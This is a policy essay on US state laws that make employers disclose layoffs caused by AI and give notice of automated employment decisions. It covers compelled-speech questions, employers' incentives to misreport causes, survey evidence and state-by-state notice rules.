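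The objection was strong when the group made it. The bill would then have given a right of first bid and protection from dismissal during the notice period only to workers displaced by automation, and would have covered independent contractors only in those cases. It is hard to explain why a phone agent should have first claim on an open job when software replaces her but not when demand falls. Employers choose to automate and do not choose a recession, and supporters could cite that difference. But employers also choose to move offices and merge departments, and the bill gave no such rights to workers who lose their jobs that way.

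The legislature largely conceded the point by putting the AI rules inside the existing WARN Act and dropping the extra rights. Both firms now have to give the same 60 days' notice and face the same penalties for giving none. The remaining difference is the four additions to the notice. These can be justified without deciding whose workers deserve more, because the state already has other data on recessions but no good source on automation.

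A weaker form of the complaint still holds. An employer that cites automation gets a label at the top of its notice and a place in the state's summaries, while one that blames the economy gets neither. A firm with mixed reasons therefore has some incentive to emphasize reasons other than automation. California could have avoided this by requiring every WARN notice to give the main reasons for the layoff, chosen from a list that included lost business, relocation and automation. Every employer would then have the same duty, and the state would learn what share of large layoffs firms attribute to AI. That share is hard to interpret when the other firms give no reason.

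### Costs, timing and trade secrets

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Writing the notice required by the law as passed should cost little. An employer planning to replace 270 phone agents with a voice assistant already knows how many agents it is replacing, what they do and what kind of system it bought. Legal advice about whether AI's role was substantial costs more, especially in close cases. Defining "substantial" with a percentage in the law, or publishing guidance with worked examples, would reduce that cost more than removing any of the four items.

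New York's bill would burden employers more, because a business with 51 employees would have to report every year even if it had laid no one off. State Senator George Borrello called it "very onerous" before voting against it. He also asked whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count. In that case no employee would have lost a job, and a position would have gone unfilled only if he had meant to create one. The labor department would have to settle thousands of cases like this before its totals were very informative.

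Borrello suggested that the department run a survey instead. A well-designed sample could cost employers far less than universal reporting, and an agency can reword a survey question much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Firms with something to hide won't answer a voluntary survey, but they may not answer a mandatory one honestly either, and the $500 daily fine is for companies that don't submit a report. A mandatory survey whose individual replies the agency keeps confidential may be the better way to collect national or statewide figures, but it would do nothing for the workers in a particular layoff, who need a notice.

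The California Chamber also objected that SB 951 would impose new mandates before the state had finished reviewing its WARN Act. Newsom had ordered that review in May 2026, along with a public dashboard that would use unemployment insurance data to track AI's effects on employment. He signed the bill four months after ordering the review, so he evidently didn't see a conflict. Unemployment claims can show that phone agents are losing work, but not why their employers let them go, so the notices and the dashboard would supply different information.

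Trade secrets are a narrower concern. A firm may not want competitors to know which system it uses, or that it has automated a task they still pay people to do. Leaving out the vendor's name resolves the first worry. The second remains because the notice must list the automated functions, but a firm can hardly hide those from the workers it lays off, some of whom will soon work for its competitors. The requirement to name a "specific" type of system could still cause disputes if a firm built something unusual. New York's bill poses less risk to trade secrets because the state would publish only aggregates, although firms would have to tell the department much more about their AI.

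### Federal pre-emption

The federal WARN Act is unlikely to override, or *pre-empt*, these state rules. It leaves workers' other legal rights in place, and states including New York and California have long required more notice than it does or covered smaller layoffs.

A new federal law on AI could override SB 951. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called on Congress to override many of them. The order cannot override a state statute, but Congress could, and the effect on SB 951 would depend largely on the wording. A ban on state laws that regulate AI models would not affect SB 951, because it governs what employers write in a letter and places no limits on any system. A ban on laws that impose special duties on users of AI might cover it. California would reply that SB 951 is a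 labor law and that, because it includes "other automated technology", it treats a voice assistant the same as an ordinary phone menu.

Some employers would welcome a national rule, if only to avoid filling in a different form in each state. Goldfarb also favors one but wants it to be enforceable. The Clarity Act might not replace the state notices, because its reports would go to a federal agency, while California's notices go to workers and local officials.

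### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts usually review laws that compel speech closely, but they are more lenient about some factual disclosures by businesses. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women who had been injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's power to discipline him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

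That test is easy for a government to pass, so the main dispute is often over whether it applies. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the court held that it did not. The case concerned a 2010 law meant to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo earned from minerals. Companies that used tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had to investigate where the minerals came from. If a company could not rule out that a product's minerals had financed these groups, it had to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and on its own website that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

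The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the required description in 2014 and did so again in 2015, by two votes to one. It held that *Zauderer* covers advertising and product labels, and that these reports were neither. It added that the rule would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the government had not shown that the description would help reduce the violence, and because the words amounted to a confession that a company's products were "ethically tainted". The companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports, but they did not have to use the government's phrase.

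An employer could rely heavily on this decision. A layoff notice, like a securities filing, is not an advertisement. SB 951 also makes the employer recite a sentence it may sincerely disagree with. The managers of a call center with falling demand might say that "technology displacement" is the state's theory about why they laid people off, not a fact. They could add that California has no proof that the label will help anyone.

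But "technology displacement" is a much milder phrase than "not conflict free". It describes a change in how a firm works, without implying that the firm helped pay for a war. An employer also knows its own layoff decisions better than anyone, whereas a phone manufacturer might have to trace tin through a dozen suppliers. Employers have had to state facts about their layoffs in WARN notices since the 1980s, and the number of jobs and the functions to be automated look like facts of the same kind. The label is the part of the law most vulnerable to challenge, and a court could strike it down and leave the rest, much as the Washington court did.

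Part of the dispute is over what "uncontroversial" means. AI's effect on jobs is a heated political subject, and if that were enough to make a disclosure controversial, few AI disclosure rules would survive. If the word means only that the facts are not in serious doubt, the rules are safe in clear cases, such as a firm reporting that it replaced 270 agents with software. They are not safe in marginal cases, such as a firm whose share of AI-related cuts is between 29 and 36 percent depending on how it counts, because that firm would have to give an opinion.

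The Washington court's decisions don't bind the federal courts in California, which follow the Ninth Circuit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because it saw those reports as compelled opinions on contested subjects. A count of automated jobs is less like an opinion than those reports were. New York's bill may be harder to defend in court if it becomes law, because companies would also have to explain their "business objectives" in using AI, and an explanation of motives is easier to call an opinion than a count is.

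Free-speech concerns can also stop a bill before it reaches a court. In November 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that two of the bill's sponsors were among the state lawmakers whom Meta's AI had falsely linked to sexual harassment allegations, and that the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have put warnings on fiction and other work that nobody takes as fact.

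Hochul's reasoning doesn't apply easily to layoffs. The accuracy warning would have appeared on everything a platform produced, including correct answers, while a layoff-cause disclosure applies to one event and only when the employer's own records support it. Her administration also introduced the checkbox. The veto is better evidence about the politics. A bill with almost no opponents in the legislature failed after companies raised a constitutional objection that no court had ruled on. The AI Labor Information Act passed by much narrower margins.

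## Whether firms report the cause truthfully

The laws in New York, California and Connecticut rely on employers to report what caused a layoff. So far, employers have told New York State and the public very different things. In the first year of New York's checkbox, no firm that filed a layoff notice there named AI as a cause. Employers across the country publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts they announced. The share attributed to AI in surveys of people who lost jobs falls in between, at 1 percent and 13 percent.

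Some firms may well be misleading one audience or the other. But these figures measure different things, and all of them could be accurate.

### What the figures count

New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers in almost a year, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May that employers still had not mentioned AI. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation. Giella repeated the finding in December, but only for that first year, so an employer may have ticked the box for AI since then.

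The fact that none of the 162 employers ticked the box doesn't show that any of them lied. If AI had caused the layoffs at 1 percent of filers and everyone answered honestly, there would still be a 20 percent chance of seeing no ticks (0.99¹⁶²). If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. The notices therefore make it unlikely that more than about 2 percent of these employers believed they should tick the box.

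The figure of 142,393 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of announced cuts. The count records the reasons employers give, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. The firm also counts planned cuts, some of them years away. Its November *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) mentions that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A company with a plan like that may not owe anyone a layoff notice for years, and may never owe one if it shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

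A few large announcements can dominate this count. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI through July, but only about 8,700 in the next three months. In November the number jumped to 20,992, more than 16 times October's, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. AI's real effect on jobs can hardly have changed that much in a month. The 21 percent share is also partly due to a fall in other cuts. Employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts of all kinds than in the same months of 2025. If the total had stayed level, AI's share would have been 12 percent.

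When the polling firm Gallup asked workers instead, 1 percent of those unemployed because of a layoff named AI or automation as the primary reason, according to James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that the February 2026 survey included 660 such people, so 1 percent is about seven of them. The most common answers were restructuring (15 percent), cost-cutting (11 percent) and the wider economy (11 percent), according to Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs*. James and Pendell caution that AI may have influenced some of the layoff decisions without the workers hearing about it.

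Verasight's 2025 poll, *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, found a much higher figure, with 13 percent of people who had lost a job in the past year believing that AI had played a role and another 14 percent unsure. But only 139 people answered, so the margin of error is large. It is 10.2 points for results near 50 percent and about 7 points for a result of 13 percent, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 20 percent. The question also made it easier to name AI, because Verasight asked directly whether AI had played a role, while Gallup asked people to describe the main reason in their own words. Only 4 percent of Verasight's respondents said that AI had replaced their role outright, which is much closer to Gallup's result.

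| Source | Who gives the reason | Cases covered | How often they name AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Employers, to the state | 162 employers, from March 2025 to early 2026 | Never |
| Challenger's count | Employers, to the public | 692,510 announced cuts, January to November 2026 | 21% of cuts |
| Gallup's survey | Workers, in their own words | 660 people unemployed after a layoff, February 2026 | 1%, as the primary reason |
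| Verasight's poll | Workers, asked about AI directly | 139 people who had lost a job in the past year, mid-2025 | 13%, as playing a role |

The gap between Challenger's 21 percent and Gallup's 1 percent mostly disappears when both are calculated as shares of all layoffs. Challenger's figure is a share of announced cuts, which are a small part of that total. American employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026, according to the official figures that James and Pendell cite. If that month was typical, the total for eleven months was about 21 million, and the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI were 0.7 percent of it. The comparison is rough, since some of the announced cuts haven't happened yet and the 21 million includes people dismissed for poor work.

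The call center that cut 370 jobs could appear differently in all four sources without anyone lying. If its press release mentioned a new AI system, Challenger could record the cuts under AI. The manager filling in New York's form might leave the box empty because demand had fallen too. A phone agent whose boss called the cuts a "restructuring" would give Gallup that reason. If Verasight asked the same agent whether AI had played a role, she would remember the voice assistant and say yes.

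Even employment lawyers differ on whether the form's checkbox is mandatory. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call it mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, while National Law Review writes that employers may wonder whether it is.

Amazon offers a more direct test because it has addressed both the state and the public. *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (HR Grapevine, 2026) reports that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the companies that filed New York notices without ticking the box. Yet *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon among the large firms that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. Amazon may have told the state and the public different things about the same layoffs, or it may have had other jobs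 in mind when it talked about AI, since the notices cover only the jobs it cut in New York. An official with access to Amazon's planning documents could probably find out which explanation is right, but an outsider can't.

### Reasons to name AI, and reasons not to

Two firms may lay off the same number of people, one because it is losing customers and the other because software now does the work. Investors are likely to prefer the second firm. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) describes executives and investors as generally bullish about what AI can do for profits. A struggling firm therefore has a motive to falsely attribute its layoffs to AI, a practice called AI washing.

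The most direct evidence that firms act on this motive is a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, a job-search website. Fifty-nine percent said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the survey in its analysis of SB 951.

This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds. A company that emphasizes AI isn't lying if AI did contribute to the layoffs. Hiring managers don't usually write their company's announcements or file its notices with the state, and "stakeholders" could mean investors, customers or the managers' own bosses. A job-search site also benefits from surveys that get into the news. Another result from the same survey is more suggestive. About 55 percent of the companies expected layoffs in 2026, and 44 percent of those named AI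 as a top driver, which comes to 24 percent of all the companies, far below 59 percent. The gap would be good evidence of AI washing if both questions covered the same companies and period, but it isn't clear that they did.

Researchers could use share prices to test whether investors reward firms for blaming layoffs on AI. They would compare returns in the days after layoffs that firms blamed on AI with returns after similar layoffs that firms blamed on weak demand. But a firm that blames weak demand also tells investors that its demand is weak, and its shares might fall for that reason alone. A fair test would compare firms that blamed AI with firms that didn't, using only firms whose sales problems were already public. Without such a test, the reward from investors is only a plausible assumption.

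Firms also have reasons not to name AI as the cause of layoffs. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells human-resources software, warned of "real reputational risk" in explicitly attributing layoffs to AI. Remaining employees may look for other jobs if they expect software to replace them next, and customers who dislike talking to machines may leave.

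Regulators can add to this reluctance when they try to help workers. A New York bill called the Automation Displacement Protection Act would give workers a 90-day transition period, with either continued pay or retraining, when automation eliminates their jobs. According to National Law Review, employers that break the rules could lose state grants and tax incentives for five years and pay up to $10,000 a day for willful violations. These protections might be worth having, but if workers get them only when automation eliminated their jobs, employers have a strong reason to name another cause. The right of first bid that California dropped from SB 951 would have created the same problem.

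A firm can respond to both pressures by talking about AI to investors but not mentioning it on the state's form. Public announcements will then tend to overstate AI's role, and official notices to understate it. The true number of layoffs caused by AI may not lie between the two counts, because a firm that replaces 30 people and tells no one may appear in neither.

Giella reports that the firms citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Challenger's count doesn't show whether AI is spreading to new industries or whether mentioning it has just become fashionable there.

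### Whether honesty pays

Suppose the call center is in New York, and its managers know that AI was a substantial cause of the 370 layoffs. They expect that ticking the box would cost the firm $200,000 through bad publicity and resignations. If they leave it empty and are exposed, they expect worse publicity, costing $500,000. Without audits, only a leak or a lawsuit would expose them, and they put the chance of that at 1 percent. The expected cost of leaving the box empty is therefore $5,000, one-fortieth of the cost of ticking it.

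Now suppose the state audits one notice in ten, and an audit detects a false answer 60 percent of the time. Audits would then expose 6 percent of false answers, and leaks or lawsuits would bring the total to about 7 percent. The table shows the average cost of falsely leaving the box empty under different penalties. Ticking it would cost $200,000. The penalties are based on California's rates for employers that give no notice at all, assuming each worker earns $200 a day.

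| Penalty for a false answer | Expected cost without audits | Expected cost with audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| $30,000 (a fine of $500 a day for 60 days) | $5,300 | $37,100 |
| $4.44 million (60 days' back pay for 370 workers) | $49,400 | $345,800 |

Reporting the cause truthfully costs a firm less than lying only if the penalty for a false answer is large. The penalty would have to be about $2.4 million if the state audits firms and $19.5 million if it doesn't. Neither New York nor California clearly has a penalty that large.

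Many managers will still answer an official question honestly if they understand it. If the question is vague, even they may answer inaccurately. A vague question also protects less honest managers, because an auditor can hardly prove an answer false when AI's share of the cuts depends on how one counts. A detection rate of 60 percent is far too optimistic in such cases.

The same reasoning applies to AI washing. A firm that expects investors to reward it for citing AI will want to tick the box even if AI had little to do with its layoffs. An auditor who checked only firms that left the box empty would miss this.

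The 2003 federal audit suggests that employers gave layoff notice in only 36 percent of the cases where the law seemed to require it (717 of 1,974). The study is old, and some of the missing notices may have been lost or covered by an exception. But a missing notice is fairly easy to detect, since anyone can see that a factory has closed. Employers have less reason to fear giving a false cause for a layoff, because that is much harder to detect.

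As a cheaper first step than a full audit, New York's labor department could compare each notice with what the employer told investors and the press about the same layoffs, and ask for an explanation when they conflict. This would make it harder for firms to give inconsistent accounts, but it would not catch a firm that never mentions AI to anyone.

### Measuring the effect without asking employers

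Economists can avoid relying on employers' honesty by comparing occupations that AI could affect heavily with occupations it could barely affect. Hartley and colleagues scored 85 groups of occupations on how much language models could speed up their tasks, and used the scores to predict what share of workers in each group would use AI. They tested whether the high-scoring groups did worse than the others after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If job postings fell by 10 percent for phone agents and by 6 percent for electricians, for example, the 4-point difference would be a rough estimate of AI's effect. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that postings for both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

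The study found no clear effect. For every 10 points of predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The results rule out a fall in postings of more than about 8 percent and a rise in monthly job loss of more than about 0.37 percentage points.

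Hartley and colleagues conclude that these limits rule out anything close to the mass displacement that people fear. That seems fair for job postings but is less reassuring for layoffs. Only about 1.1 percent of workers become unemployed in a normal month, so a rise of 0.37 percentage points would mean that a third more people were losing their jobs.

The result was different when the researchers used an exposure score from the AI company Anthropic. Postings fell by 11 percent for every 10 points of predicted use, a result unlikely to be chance. The researchers give it little weight because Anthropic's score relies largely on where people already use AI. Firms that are short of money may adopt AI and cut hiring at the same time, which would make AI look responsible for the cuts. That is a good reason to doubt the 11 percent figure, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

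Studies like this do not prove that employers are exaggerating, although they are sometimes read that way. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she saw no sign in the data of AI replacing workers on a large scale. She and the employers who named AI could both be right. Even if AI caused all 142,393 of the cuts, they would be under 1 percent of the year's layoffs, too few to show up in a comparison of whole occupations. The data Hartley and colleagues used also end in February 2025 for postings and November 2025 for job losses, before employers announced any of those cuts.

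Claims for unemployment benefits provide another check. They come from workers at firms of every size, including those too small to owe a layoff notice, and agencies receive them soon after the job ends. Hartley and colleagues cite a study of California's claims that also found little effect from AI. But claims omit people who don't apply or don't qualify, such as graduates who have never had a job. Like job postings, they also don't record a firm's reasons, so a laid-off worker still has to learn from her employer why she lost her job.

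Confidential surveys can give a more accurate picture of why firms cut jobs. Hartley and colleagues note that firms surveyed by economists expect AI to reduce their headcount, whereas none of New York's 162 filers attributed their planned layoffs to AI. The expected cuts may not happen, but the contrast suggests that firms are franker when their answers are confidential. A survey could also ask for facts from each firm's records instead of a cause, including when it installed an AI system, how much work it had and how many people it employed in each occupation. Statisticians could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that had not.

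If the agency wants to ask about the cause, it can do so without learning any one firm's true answer. In a *randomized response* survey, every manager flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer yes, and those who get tails say truthfully whether AI was a main reason for their layoffs. If 55 percent say yes, the true share is about 10 percent, since half the managers said yes because of the coin and a tenth of the others did so truthfully. A yes can't embarrass a firm, because it may have come from the coin. But the coin also makes the results much less precise. With 10,000 firms the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, but with New York's 162 filers it would be about 15.

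### Jobs that nobody lost

AI can also reduce employment without layoffs if firms hire fewer people. Most studies of the period through 2025 found limited effects on employment and wages, as Hartley and colleagues note, but some found harm to young and entry-level workers. Slower hiring could cause that harm as easily as layoffs could.

AI could reduce employment substantially by leading firms to hire fewer people. Suppose that slower hiring left a country with 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend predicted. If AI caused even a tenth of that gap, it would account for 150,000 missing jobs, more than all the American cuts that employers attributed to it in the first eleven months of 2026. But any such estimate would depend heavily on the assumption that employment would have kept growing as before. Firms might have slowed their hiring anyway because of higher interest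 rates or because they had hired too many people a few years earlier. Researchers would need other evidence to work out how much of the gap AI caused.

Layoff notices can't supply that evidence, because nobody has been laid off. The reports that New York's legislature wants would help somewhat, since employers would have to count positions that they "chose not to refill" because of AI. An insurer would have to count the position of a claims handler who retires and isn't replaced. But if it doubled its business with the same 50 claims handlers, when it would once have hired 50 more, it would have no position to refill and could truthfully report that AI had eliminated no jobs.

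## American rules on telling people that software helped decide about them

The layoff notices in New York, California and Connecticut cover why a firm cut jobs. An employee who wants to know why the firm chose her needs a decision notice, but no federal law gives workers a general right to one. Four states and New York City have passed their own rules, though most do not apply yet.

A notice can be accurate but too vague to be useful. Suppose Calder Mutual, the insurer that ranked its 300 employees with software, tells them only that it "may use automated tools in personnel decisions". The program ranked one employee 290th because it counted her three months of medical leave as low output, but the notice would give her no reason to suspect a mistake. To find it, she would need to know that a program ranked her using her monthly output and that Calder used the ranking to choose whom to lay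 off. She would also need to know how much the ranking counted relative to her manager's opinion, since an error in a score that nobody relied on isn't worth contesting. If Calder gave its main reasons for choosing her, she could trace the mistake to her leave. She would then need the name of someone who can change the decision.

If Calder had announced the program before using it, she could have asked for her leave to be left out, and correcting the list would have been easy. But an advance notice is usually general, because there is no result to explain yet. A notice after an adverse decision can give one person's score and reasons, but by then the firm has a decision to defend.

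### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, normally within 30 days. The reasons must be specific, such as "length of employment". A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

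With a simple scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a rejection by subtracting the applicant's points from what successful applicants typically get. If they typically get 40 points for time in their job and 30 for income, and a rejected applicant got 10 and 25, her short time in the job is the main reason because it left her 30 points behind, while her income left her only 5 behind. Machine-learning models are harder to explain because their inputs interact. Some lenders divide the effect among the inputs with Shapley values, the method used to split the call center's 30 overlapping job losses between AI and falling demand. As in that case, a different method can give a different answer, so the "main reason" may depend partly on how the lender calculates it.

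The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said in 2022 guidance that lenders may not use models too complex for them to explain accurately. Guidance doesn't bind courts, and the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for complicated software.

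Credit law has another advantage over the newer employment laws. A lender owes reasons for every refusal, whether a loan officer or a program made it, so the lender never has to decide whether software played a large enough part. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so a law that requires an explanation only when software was involved has to define how much involvement counts.

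### Which rules apply in December 2026

Only two of the six main rules on employment decisions now require notices. An employee in California, Colorado or Connecticut has to wait.

| Rule | Notice duties begin | Employment decisions covered | How much the software must matter | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force; enforced since July 2023 | Hiring and promotion | It outweighs every other criterion or overrules other findings | City agency |
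| Illinois's HB 3773 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and others | No minimum | State civil rights agency; workers can also sue |
| California's privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | Hiring, promotion, pay, work assignment and dismissal | It decides without real human involvement | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Employment in general | It is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Attorney general |
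| California's SB 947 | July 1, 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | The employer "primarily relied upon" it | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | October 1, 2027, for tools deployed from then on | Hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge | It is a substantial factor | Attorney general |

**New York City.** An employer must tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses a covered tool, and must name the qualifications the tool will assess. It must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, and post a summary of the results. The law doesn't require employers to give reasons for a rejection, and it doesn't cover dismissals.

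**Illinois** amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which requires employers to notify employees when they use AI in any of a long list of decisions, from recruitment to discharge, and forbids uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. The law leaves the timing and form of the notice to rules from the state's Department of Human Rights. This notice duty is the broadest of the six, but the statute itself requires employers to disclose little more than the fact that they use AI.

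California's privacy rules apply only to businesses large enough, or dependent enough on personal data, to fall under the state's consumer privacy act. Those businesses must explain a system's purpose before using it and, on request, how it reached a result about a particular person. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but with "vastly different thresholds".

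SB 947 has no such size limit, but its notice comes only after a decision. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the new bill without any notice before use. The legislature then narrowed it. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it first applied whenever an employer used software "to assist in making" a decision. Earlier drafts would also have let workers obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data and sue for damages. Workers will now get a description of the data, and only officials can enforce the law.

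Connecticut's act will require employers to give written notice before a decision, and an interaction notice when a person deals directly with the software, according to Epstein Becker Green. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* places the act closer to Colorado's law than to New York City's, because it relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of bias audits. The starting date could leave a large gap. Ogletree Deakins explains that an employer "deploys" a tool when it puts the tool into use, so an employer that installs a ranking program in September 2027 might argue that it never owes anyone a notice about that program. The act clearly covers discharge but excludes decisions about productivity monitoring, and an employer that dismisses the people ranked lowest on monitoring data may try to use that exclusion.

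The attorney general there must also let employers fix a violation before taking formal action, according to Workforce Bulletin. This requirement lasts until the end of 2027, so it covers the first three months of the notice duties.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024. It would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that the state rewrote the law partly in response to federal pressure, including the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. The new law mostly requires disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that it takes effect on January 1 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

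The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, requires notice both before use and after an adverse decision. A prominent public posting is enough for the first notice, so a line on Calder's staff website might satisfy it.

The second is more detailed. Within 30 days of the decision, the firm must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must explain how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. It must also tell the person how to correct that data and how to request a review by someone who has authority to change the result and doesn't simply defer to the software.

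The statute doesn't expressly require firms to give the reasons for a decision, which are probably what most people want to know. The attorney general's office added that requirement in its August draft regulations, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). A firm would have to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and, as in credit law, citing its internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a score was one of the main reasons, the firm would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one example, an employer would tell a rejected applicant that a program's score and the interviewers' scores had counted equally.

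However, the draft would allow but not require a firm to disclose the range of scores other people received. Without that range, an employee who learns that she scored 41 can't tell whether her score is nearly good enough or far too low.

Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm for employers, warned that employers couldn't use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual result. This restriction is a real burden, particularly for small employers that buy software they can't inspect. But an employer that can't find out why a program ranked someone 290th also can't check whether the ranking was lawful, so dismissing her on that basis would be risky even if the employer owed her no notice.

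Businesses have a better complaint about timing, since the final rules would appear only shortly before firms had to follow them. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise isn't binding. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months for firms to comply after the rules became final. Crenshaw also wrote that the state's revised draft of October 6 still went beyond the statute in several places. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations wanted the state to strengthen the rules instead.

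Enforcement may be too weak to worry many employers. Workers can't sue under the law, and the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

### Deciding whether the duty applies

An employer is the first to judge whether its software mattered enough to require a notice, and often nobody else knows that software was involved. An employee who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer decided that none was required or used no software at all, so she is unlikely to complain.

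The thresholds differ, so the same process can fall under one law and outside another. A firm might promote people based on a program's score and a manager's rating, each counting for half. New York City's rules cover a score that outweighs every other criterion, so this firm wouldn't have to give notice, but it would if the score counted for 51 percent. California's privacy rules wouldn't apply if the manager understood the score, considered other information and could overrule the score. Colorado would require notice, because a score that counts for half is far more than a trivial factor. In Illinois, the score's weight doesn't affect whether the law applies.

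Written weights may not reveal much. Calder's managers changed nothing on the program's list, which is suspicious, but this doesn't settle who made the decision, because they might have picked the same people without the program.

Calder could test this by having the managers write their own list before they see the ranking. Suppose their list shares 70 names with the program's, but after seeing the ranking they approve all 120 of the program's choices. Then 50 people lost their jobs because of the ranking. Few employers will run such a test voluntarily, since the people they dismissed could use a bad result as evidence.

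SB 947 deals with part of the problem by shifting the burden of proof. The law forbids employers to dismiss anyone solely on the basis of software, and requires a person to corroborate any result the employer primarily relies on. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), once officials show in a case about these duties that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. This helps a good deal once a case exists, but someone first has to discover the system, and an employee who received no notice is poorly placed to do that.

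Colorado's October draft included a presumption that software had materially influenced a decision. Crenshaw urged the state to narrow it to the statutory standard. A presumption makes it harder for a firm to exempt itself, but it produces more notices about software that did not affect the decision. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 7. Colorado's statute reduces that risk by excluding spell-checkers, ordinary spreadsheets and tools that only summarize information for a person to review.

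A legislature could also set two thresholds. Telling an employee that a program ranked her takes one sentence, so that duty could apply to almost any use of a score or ranking. The more demanding duty to give detailed reasons could apply only where the software substantially influenced the decision. The employee would then at least know enough to dispute her employer's judgment that the software's influence was too small to require reasons.

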